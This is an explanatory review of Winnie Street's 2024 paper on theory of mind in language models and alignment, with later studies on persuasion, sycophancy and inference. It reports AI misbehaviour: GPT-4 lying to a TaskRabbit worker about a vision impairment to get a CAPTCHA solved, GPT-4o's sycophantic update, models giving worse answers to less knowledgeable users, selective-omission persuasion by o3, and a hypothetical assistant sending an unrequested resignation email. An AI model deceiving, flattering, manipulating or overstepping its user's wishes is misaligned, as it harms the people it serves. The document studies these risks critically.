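# Winnie Street's 2024 paper on theory of mind in language models and AI alignment

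## The paper, its main terms and its reception

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems that learn from text to produce language. In May 2024 Winnie Street of Google Research in London published *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, a short paper on what follows if these models can work out what people believe, want and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Street argues that this ability could make LLMs both easier to align with human values and more dangerous, often through the same mechanism.

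Street wrote the seven-page paper alone for the first Workshop on Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction, held at CHI 2024, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. She posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 13 May 2024. The paper contains no experiment. Street reviews research on what theory of mind does for people and asks what each effect would look like in an LLM.

Half of the paper is about interactions with a single user. It covers working out what the user wants (goal specification), adjusting the tone and content of answers to suit the user (conversational adaptation), and empathy and anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to something that is not human). The other half is about groups, and covers conflicts between people's values, cooperation and competition, and moral judgement. Street discusses both opportunities and risks under each heading, and ends each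 half with a list of research she would like to see.

### Theory of mind, orders of intentionality, alignment

The usual illustration of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. In the version that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the sandwich under the couch. When Sally comes back, she will look for it on the table. To predict this, a person has to distinguish where the sandwich is from where Sally thinks it is. Someone who tracked only the sandwich would say the couch. Psychologists use false beliefs for the test because, if Sally's belief were true, a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally at all.

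The order of intentionality is the number of mental states in a chain of nested thoughts. "I think you believe that she knows" has three. The Sally story needs two, the child's own thought and Sally's belief. A fifth-order thought, such as "I suspect that Ann knows that Ben hopes that Cara believes that Dan is angry", is already hard to follow. According to the psychology research reviewed in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), children normally manage the second order by the age of four or five, and most adults reach at least the fifth. Some researchers start counting at zero, so the same task can have a lower number in another paper.

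Street uses "alignment" to mean designing and deploying AI systems so that they behave in accordance with human values. She leaves open whether these are the values of the designer, the user, the distributor or society. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, she splits the problem into the technical challenge of encoding values in a system and evaluating the result, and the normative challenge of deciding what values to encode and whose.

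Theory of mind could help with both the normative and the technical questions of alignment. A model's inferences about people can inform the normative question by indicating what those people care about. If the model can also act on these inferences, theory of mind becomes a technique for producing aligned behaviour. According to Street, the normative value probably depends on whether the inferences are accurate, and the technical value on whether the system can turn them into suitable actions. For example, a model might correctly infer that a user is frightened by a diagnosis but respond unsuitably with a page of survival statistics. It might also mistake a curious user for a frightened one and reply too gently.

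The distinction is useful because LLMs sometimes meet one condition and fail the other. But accuracy may help less with the normative question than her wording suggests, because knowing exactly what each party to a dispute wants does not settle whose wishes should prevail. Street seems to accept something like this, since she allows that a system should sometimes thwart a user's goals even when it has understood them perfectly.

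### An argument from human psychology

Street argues that theory of mind has certain effects in humans and that LLMs show something like it, or soon will, so similar effects may appear when LLMs interact with people.

There is a gap between the premises and the conclusion that Street does not spell out. In people, theory of mind comes with many other things, such as a body, a childhood, a reputation to protect and some capacity to feel what others feel. If children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, one of these other things could be the cause, and an LLM might then have theory of mind without being more cooperative. This matters more in some cases than in others. To fit an explanation to what a listener already knows, an LLM only needs to guess correctly about the listener, by whatever means. It is much shakier to infer that theory of mind will make LLMs more cooperative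 because it seems to do so in children.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and in May 2024 the evidence for it was mixed. Street said so, but she saw a strong signal that performance improved as models grew and received more fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), and she noted that some models already matched or beat people on some tasks. She cites a stress test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues at that point, which is an odd choice of support. Hu and colleagues cite the same work as negative evidence because the models failed on adversarial examples, which suggests that shallow heuristics could explain their successes.

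The dispute had begun the year before. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested a series of models on 40 classic false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved virtually none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40 per cent, roughly the level of children aged three and a half. Tomer Ullman, later a co-author with Hu, responded by altering the stories slightly. In one of the original stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and several models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had passed before still predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn.

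However, Hu and colleagues point out that in a later experiment people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, though not as badly as the LLMs. They also describe a 2023 result that is directly relevant to Street's two conditions. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters in a social scenario believed, but struggled to work out what to do in response.

### The higher-order study

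Street also gathered evidence of her own, releasing a preprint with nine co-authors in the same month as the workshop paper. *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* published the final version on 2 January 2026. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each about a social situation with three to five characters, and attached 20 true-or-false statements to each. Ten of the statements concerned mental states, from the second order to the sixth. The other ten concerned plain facts of matching complexity, to check that wrong answers did not come just from losing track of the story.

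For the human baseline, the researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK with English as a first language, each of whom judged a single statement. For the five LLMs, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers instead of reading its written answer. They counted the answer as "true" when T / (T + F) exceeded one half, where T is the total probability of "true" in its various capitalisations and F is the total for "false".

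Three of the models did badly. LaMDA labelled every statement true, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and PaLM scored 59 per cent. The other two came close to the human scores.

| Order of intentionality | Flan-PaLM (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) | Humans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| 6 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All | 84 | 89 | 90 |

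The researchers took the majority view as the single human answer to each statement, so the human score of 98 per cent at the fifth order is the share of statements the majority got right, not the share of people who were right. A majority is usually more accurate than its average member, which makes this a fairly demanding baseline.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 scored 93 per cent at the sixth order, against 82 for adults. The abstract says that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at that order, but by the researchers' own test the difference was not statistically significant. The gap is six answers out of 56, and the 56 come from only 14 distinct statements, each tested under four conditions. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. One of the risks Street raises about groups in the workshop paper depends on LLMs reaching higher orders than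 humans can follow, and the study supports that idea less than its abstract implies.

The overall result holds up better. Across all orders, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the human majority, on stories that the team wrote by hand so that they could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers became more cautious about what to conclude from this result between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint's abstract, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) credited the best models with a generalised capacity for theory of mind. They left that phrase out of the journal abstract, and in the new discussion they warn that performance on true-or-false questions in a controlled test may not carry over to dialogue or to interactions among several agents. In both versions they decline to say whether the scores are evidence of theory of mind proper.

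### What it means to "have" theory of mind

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from that last question. When people watch someone act, they attribute a mental state to that person. A researcher who says that an LLM "has" theory of mind may mean that it attributes the same mental state as a person would when given the same action, or that it does so by the same kind of computation.

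Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the right answer whenever the table contains it, but nobody would say that the program had learned to multiply as people do. Each time it fails, an engineer can add the missing entry, which raises its score without changing its method. They suspect that something similar happens with commercial models, whose developers can train them on the examples that critics publish.

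Most of the positive findings from 2023 and 2024 show that LLMs match human answers, and most of the negative ones suggest that they do not use human methods. Both can be true, so the evidence is less contradictory than it looks. Hu and colleagues want research to focus on how models compute their answers. They also note that harder tests can make models look less capable than they are. A model may fail the transparent-bag story because it has trouble with what "transparent" implies, even if it can track Sam's beliefs.

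Street's argument seems to need mostly the behavioural sense of theory of mind. If an LLM reliably infers that a user is lonely and exploits that loneliness, the user is no better off if the inference was unlike a human's. But the inference would have to be reliable in open conversation, where the effects she describes would occur. Open conversation is very different from test stories, and a lookup table fails on any case that nobody entered. The computation therefore matters to her argument indirectly, as a guide to whether good test results will hold outside the test.

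### Newer models

Results from 2026 strengthen the second premise, with some qualifications. The most negative result concerns an older model, GPT-4o. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that it came close to human judgements in a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions also fitted poorly with the mental states it attributed to them, which is hard to reconcile with a single coherent model of how minds drive behaviour.

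*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 LLMs released since May 2024 on a task closer to Street's technical condition, because the models had to act on what they inferred. The LLM plays a character in a room where others hide objects, move them, and come and go. At the end of a turn, it learns who will have to name the contents of a container. It can then tell someone what it knows or ask for information, losing half a point either way, or pass and lose nothing. Telling a teammate is worth the half point if they left before the object was moved, but not if they saw everything.

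Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The newest reached human level at modelling what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. When models could reason in writing first, even older ones did well on the tasks about others, and the best were close to perfect on all the tasks. Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding irrelevant events or more changes in what a character knew or believed. For models that answered at once, the irrelevant events made little consistent difference, but the extra changes lowered scores, as one would expect if the models were tracking beliefs. The human comparison is limited to ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman uses them only to show that the tasks are clear and doable.

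*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 251 human participants in economic games. In one game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the program playing the employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less under ordinary instructions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 outperformed the human players.

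A result from Sohail and colleagues supports Hu's warning about scores. They instructed some models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, and every model they tried this on earned more. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but Gemini's were worse. Gemini's average payoff still rose from 14.2 to 22.4, so its improvement did not come from accurately predicting its opponent's moves.

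The premise was less secure when Street wrote than her summary suggests, though it has become much more secure since. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer new. It remains doubtful how far any of this extends to ordinary conversation, which isn't scored and often has no agreed right answer about what somebody feels.

### Reception

The workshop's organisers put the paper in the opening session, with four others on foundational questions. *ToMinHAI 2024*, a summary of the event from AI-ALOE, a US institute for AI in adult education, gives an early sign of how people read the paper. Someone who knew the paper only from this summary would take it for advocacy, because it lists all six of Street's headings as ways LLMs could help and leaves out all of her risks. It even presents her question of whether theory of mind would make LLMs cooperative or competitive as a benefit, the fostering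 of "cooperation and competition among humans".

Later authors have mostly cited Street's paper to show why the subject matters. Hu and colleagues do so when they remark that the spread of LLMs makes the question practically important. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, cites it for the risk that theory of mind will lead people into unintentional and misleading anthropomorphism. Nguyen also lists loss of privacy and deception as risks to users, and exploitation, escalating conflict and secret collusion as risks in systems of several AI agents. Street had discussed deception and competitive advantage too, arguing from human psychology, but Nguyen relies on experimental work for those points.

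Street's collaborators have used the paper more fully. In the higher-order study, they cite it for both the potential for answers that fit a user's needs and the advantage that better theory of mind would give over other people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which lists Street as a member of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, cites it on understanding what users need.

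Street also took the theme further in a 2025 essay with Chloe Loewith on mutual prediction between humans and AI, which is listed on her Google Research page, *Winnie Street*. Loewith and Street observe that people have generally predicted the animals, plants and tools they live with better than those could predict them. They suggest that AI may be the first exception.

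## Inferring what a user wants and adapting the answer

People rarely spell out everything they want from a computer. Goal specification is the step of turning a loose or ambiguous aim into an objective an AI system can pursue. Even if the system pursues that objective perfectly, the objective may not capture what the person wanted, a problem researchers call misspecification. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of litter it collects may tip out its bin and collect the same litter again.

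Street argues that ordinary users face the same problem, since they are often bad at explaining their goals to machines. In her example, a user types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find a tax adviser, complete a self-assessment or learn how filing works. An LLM with theory of mind could infer which from other clues. Someone who has just pasted in figures from a payslip probably wants to complete the form, while a student who has never had a job probably wants an explanation.

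Street thinks this could also make LLMs less uniform. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind that score well. Because RLHF pools the ratings of thousands of people, the model drifts towards answers that suit most of them. A model that infers from the conversation what a particular user wants may recover some of the lost variety, but probably not all of it. When a user gives few clues, the model's best guess is likely to be whatever a typical user wants, so people with unusual aims would benefit only if the conversation revealed those aims.

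The benefits depend on accurate inferences, and Street gives reasons to expect errors. People misread each other even when they can see a face and hear a voice, and an LLM working from text has neither. Mistakes also matter more once a system can act for the user. Street imagines someone who complains to an assistant about their boss. The user only wants the boss to clarify a new project, but the assistant infers that they want to resign and sends a resignation email. In a chat, the user could have corrected the misunderstanding with another message.

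Some problems would remain even if every inference were correct. A user may want to harm somebody, and most people would agree a system should not help. Mental states are also transitory, as Street notes in her conclusion, so a system that aligns itself with them can quickly become misaligned again. An employee may really want to resign one evening and feel differently the next morning. Longer-lasting aims, such as being able to pay the rent, are a safer guide than a mood, but the system has to tell them apart.

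### Acting on a guess or asking first

An assistant that is unsure what the user meant can ask. Street does not work out when it should, so the following calculation is not hers, and its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the model's inference is correct with probability p. Doing the right thing is worth b to the user, and doing the wrong thing causes a loss of L. Asking first costs c in time and annoyance, but always reveals what the user wants. On average, acting at once is worth pb − (1 − p)L, and asking is worth b − c. Acting is therefore better only if

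c > (1 − p)(b + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its full cost, which is the benefit the user misses plus the loss.

Let p = 0.95, b = 1 and c = 0.1. If a mistake does no damage (L = 0), the right-hand side is 0.05, which is less than c, so the system should act. The tax question is roughly like this, because a wrong guess produces an unhelpful answer and the user tries again. If L = 50, as it might for a resignation email, the right-hand side is 2.55 and the system should ask. Better theory of mind would not easily change this. At 99 per cent accuracy the right-hand side is still 0.51, and acting becomes the better choice only above about 99.8 per cent.

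The calculation also assumes that the system can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. This is a demanding requirement, because the models in Ackerman's experiment were poor at detecting gaps in their own knowledge when they had to answer immediately.

LLMs have tended to ask too few clarifying questions, at least in programming. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models wrote code without asking first for more than 60 per cent of the problems that needed clarifying. The paper's system, AlignMind, asks people about the software they want before anyone builds it. For instance, someone who requests a website that shows the latest technology news every day may only want to keep up with the news, in which case a daily digest would do.

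Gallaba and colleagues tried AlignMind on 150 scenarios. A panel of three AI judges rated its output above that of a single model instructed to do the same job. But AlignMind made 10.6 times as many calls to a model and used 30 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process), so asking takes more computing as well as the user's patience. Because the judges were AI models, the ratings are weak evidence that clients would get the software they had in mind.

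### Instructions and intentions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI takes a position on these questions in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It published a revision on 29 October 2026. In the accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions do not cover.

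Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, under this guidance, a model should use context but not let it override the details of a request.

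The passages that Mowshowitz quotes warn against two opposite errors. One is following instructions only literally, or aiming for immediate approval, which fails in cases the user did not anticipate. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgement with the model's. In OpenAI's example, which is close to Street's resignation email, a user might regret an angry email on reflection. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

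Street would give the model more freedom than OpenAI's Model Spec does, since she thinks it may sometimes have to thwart "inappropriate, uninformed or pathological desires". They mostly agree about a desire to hurt someone, since the Spec also sets firm safety boundaries. They differ more over uninformed desires, where OpenAI wants the model to supply the missing information and then let the user choose. OpenAI's rule seems better suited to a model that can be wrong about what a user wants, because the user gets a chance to correct it.

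The rule's practical effect is unclear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

### From inference to action

A correct inference helps only if the model uses it, and LLMs have often failed to. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The LLM had to say whether Mary knew about the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.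 A revised version of the study includes GPT-5.

| Model | What the person knows (% correct) | What they will do (% correct) | Whether it was reasonable (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15 per cent is far too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o seems to have judged people using facts from the story, even though it could correctly identify that they did not know those facts. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, even though the neighbour had no way of knowing about it.

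Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer to the first question back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the last question rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, so it had mostly failed to use information it already had. GPT-4o reached only 42.2 per cent. An assistant with this fault might work out that a user has not heard about a deadline, yet write a reply that assumes they know about it. These are older models, and the gap between inferring and acting has probably narrowed, because the newest models in Ackerman's experiment acted on what they inferred about others.

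Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, came closer to Street's proposal and cite her paper as pointing towards it. They used two small Llama 3 models and transcripts of people bargaining over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. They trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions from the Llama model's internal activity. Then they adjusted the Llama model's internal representations until the decoder gave the answer they wanted, for example that the other speaker badly needed water. The adjusted model and the original each wrote the next line of the conversation.

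Three AI models (o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) judged which line better reflected what the person had actually said next. Excluding ties, the adjusted versions of the two models won 63 and 67 per cent of the comparisons. This modestly supports the idea that information about mental states improves a model's replies.

However, the researchers took the beliefs, desires and intentions from human annotations, so the models did not have to infer them. When Jafari and colleagues tested inference on the same set of negotiations, their best method with the larger model got all three right 17.7 per cent of the time. People did so 43.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that the conversations are often ambiguous. The judges also looked for replies that resembled a human negotiator's, and a reply can do that without serving anyone's interests.

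### Adapting tone and content

Even when a question is clear, a model's inferences about the user can also affect how it answers. Street calls this conversational adaptation. A model might change its tone, sounding more sympathetic with someone who seems distressed or more consultative with someone who seems new to a subject. It might also change the content, by simplifying an explanation for a beginner or leaving out what the user already knows. Street considers this especially useful for search and education. She adds that AI systems might explain their own decisions better if they could judge how much detail a person can follow.

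But some people may get worse answers as a result. Street cites 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which found that LLMs gave less accurate answers to users who appeared less knowledgeable or less able to evaluate them. She calls this "sandbagging", a word that AI researchers now mostly use for deliberate underperformance on tests. Simplifying an explanation for a beginner is different, because it can leave out the exceptions to a rule but should still state the rule correctly.

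Training on human ratings could encourage this kind of inequality, because someone who cannot spot an error will not mark the answer down for it. The people affected would also find it hard to complain, because each user normally sees only their own answer. Street therefore worries about discrimination between groups of users, and also about deception and manipulation by models that can tell what a user does not know.

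### Sycophancy and warmth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their longer-term interests. Street's example is a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. A model that can predict how each answer will make the voter feel can more easily choose the pleasant one. The same ability would let it infer that the voter might, on reflection, want to hear opposing views. How the model uses this ability presumably depends on what its training rewards, and Street suspects that RLHF favours the pleasant answer because it rewards what users find helpful or engaging.

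In April 2025, a year after Street's paper, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of a model breaking its developer's published rules.

The clearest experimental evidence concerns tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote LLM replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

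The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 on all four sets of questions.) The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, whereas the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

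Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers concede that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

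Street distinguishes tone from content, but this result suggests that developers cannot safely adjust one and assume that the other will stay the same. The loss of accuracy was also greatest with sad users, for whom a sympathetic tone seems most appropriate. The experiment does not show that theory of mind causes sycophancy, because the researchers trained the models to be warm towards all users, whatever their state of mind. A model that could detect when a sad user needed the facts might do better.

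A model can also be made warmer without training. In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the same researchers instructed two of the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but errors still rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

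## Manipulation, emotional attachment and seeing a mind in the chatbot

Street expects LLMs to be able to deceive and manipulate people because they are getting better at inferring what people think. She draws on psychology research suggesting that people deceive by foreseeing and influencing what others think. For example, a child who blames the cat for a broken vase has to realise that a parent who was out of the room could believe it. In her conclusion, Street adds that the risk grows as LLMs' inferences become more accurate and reach higher orders of intentionality.

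A model could develop a tendency to deceive users by accident. Companies could also exploit the ability to deceive for profit, and others could use it to change what people want to buy or how they vote. Users would struggle to notice, because a model can mislead someone just by choosing which facts to leave out.

The claim that the risk grows with accuracy is the weakest part of the argument. Even if deception requires some theory of mind, having more of it may not make a better deceiver beyond a certain point. Some ways of changing people's minds may also need hardly any theory of mind.

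### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

As her main example, Street writes that GPT-4 got someone to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) after convincing them that it was visually impaired. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirms the lie in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment.

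*The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller transcript from ARC Evals, which ran the test, makes the episode less impressive. The researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account and a fake name, and carried out its browser commands by hand. When the model met a CAPTCHA while logging in to another site, it planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one before asking whether the model was a robot and another after the lie, but the second had expired by the time the model submitted the answer.

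GPT-4 still produced the excuse itself, and the excuse was well chosen because it explained why a person might need help with pictures. This suggests the model could at least roughly predict what the worker would accept. However, the worker never said they believed the excuse and just sent the next solution, so the transcript doesn't support the word "convinced". Because GPT-4 had so much human help, the case is weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

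### Persuasion without planning theory of mind

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Planning theory of mind means finding out what another agent knows and wants, then using that to plan how to change the agent's mind. They measured it with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals.

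In one version of the game, the three proposals are AI policies that affect the safety of LLMs, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows only five. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C and would prefer B if it knew everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts, for example that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes LLMs less safe. It also has to avoid revealing B's strengths. The game therefore rewards selective omission, the tactic that Street thinks users would find hard to spot.

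In the first experiment the target was a bot that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its values, given what it knew, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values in some games and had to ask about them in others.

Luck rarely works in this game. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful to the persuader's case and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

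P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in square brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that the harmful ones do not. The result peaks at about 7.5 per cent when *n* = 6.

The second experiment replaced the bot with people, who received a set of values to act on and a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people judged the proposals by their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The AI persuader in every experiment was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

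| Target | o3, hidden (% won) | Humans, hidden (% won) | o3, shown (% won) | Humans, shown (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to find out the bot's knowledge and preferences. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. But it easily beat people when it was shown the bot's mental states. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern with an earlier model, o1-preview, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* Both models seem to have been good at working out what to say when they were given the bot's mental states, but poor at discovering those states themselves.

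With human targets this weakness mattered much less. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game, yet it won about half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2 per cent of those games. People often volunteered what they wanted, and may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. In some games, proposal A was better for both sides, so not every success was manipulation. In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

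The results with human targets need some caution. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the mental states were shown, so the gap between 51 and 34 per cent could be due to chance. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. The researchers also discarded more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their supposed values. They acknowledge that o3 might have failed against the bot because of limited planning or working memory, or because the bot was so uncooperative.

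Even so, the experiments give little reason to think that a model's weakness at reading minds protects people from it. Street's claim about accuracy may be partly right. o3 did better in every experiment when it could see what the target knew and wanted, although with human targets the difference was not significant or depended on which games the researchers excluded. Models newer than o3 may also find the hidden games easier, since the newest models in Ackerman's experiment were much better than older ones at tracking what others knew.

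### Personal data and political persuasion

Another way to test the claim is to tell a model about the person it is trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

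Some of the models received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. More elaborate versions also used details such as age, gender and political party, either to train the model or to choose between its possible replies. On average, this personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no version added more than one point.

Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training (the training after a model's initial learning from text) were 3.5 points apart. The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the basic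 instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences.

Street could reply that a file of personal data differs from inference during a conversation. Even the models without a file could read everything the participant typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the file added, and are weak evidence of how much a model gained from the conversation itself. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Some of this may come from responding to the individual, but a conversation also has room for more facts, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

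Political persuasion may also be a poor guide to more personal kinds of manipulation. A good argument about taxes can work on thousands of people, but a manipulator has to know about a person's debts or loneliness to exploit them.

In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models infer people's mental states from persuasive conversations. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, extra knowledge to help it do this. It then beat GPT-5 by 22.8 per cent at predicting the beliefs of the person being persuaded, but by only 1.2 per cent at predicting their desires. This fits Street's concern that cheap open models could make manipulation widespread. However, the study tested prediction, and o3's results show that a model's success at persuading people can be a poor guide to how well it understands them.

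### Empathy and attachment

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding how someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Theory of mind supports cognitive empathy, so an LLM would not need feelings of its own to respond empathetically. Street thinks this could be valuable in psychological support, education and care for elderly people. But understanding people's feelings without sharing them can also make it easier to manipulate them.

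According to Street, empathetic replies can harm users by making them feel safe enough to tell the chatbot too much, rely on it emotionally or form a deep bond with it. Oversharing puts their privacy at risk, which can lead to financial loss or discrimination. Relying on the chatbot can crowd out other relationships and sources of information, leaving users more exposed to misinformation and to manipulation by the chatbot. The bond may also develop in unsafe ways because it lacks the shared experiences and surrounding community that most human relationships have.

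Over-disclosure looks more serious in light of the persuasion experiments. o3 struggled to find out what the target knew and wanted, but a user who confides in a chatbot gives it this information. Moore and colleagues make a similar point about their human targets, who volunteered so much that the hidden games became more like the ones in which o3 could see everything. Ibrahim's experiment also provides some support for the link between reliance and misinformation, since the warm models were especially error-prone when users mentioned feeling sad.

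Street relies on a single case to show the harm that attachment can do. She writes that in March 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after long exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza, which appeared to encourage his suicidal thoughts. His wife, whom Street quotes from the newspaper *La Libre*, was convinced that he would still be alive without those six weeks of intense conversation. His wife's testimony is a strong reason to take the danger seriously, but one case can't show how often people form such attachments or come to harm.

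The case also fits awkwardly with an argument about theory of mind, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has either failed to recognise the danger or failed to respond suitably. A more accurate understanding of the man might have helped him. People can also become attached to a system that has no theory of mind. The original ELIZA, a 1960s program, mostly turned users' statements back into questions, and some people confided in it anyway. Street called for research into whether, and how much, anthropomorphism leads to over-disclosure, over-reliance and pathological relationships.

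### Mutual theory of mind

Many people seem to see something like a mind in chatbots. Street cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67 per cent of 300 US residents were willing to attribute some degree of phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) to ChatGPT. She contrasts this with a scientific review from the same period, which found it very unlikely that LLMs were conscious.

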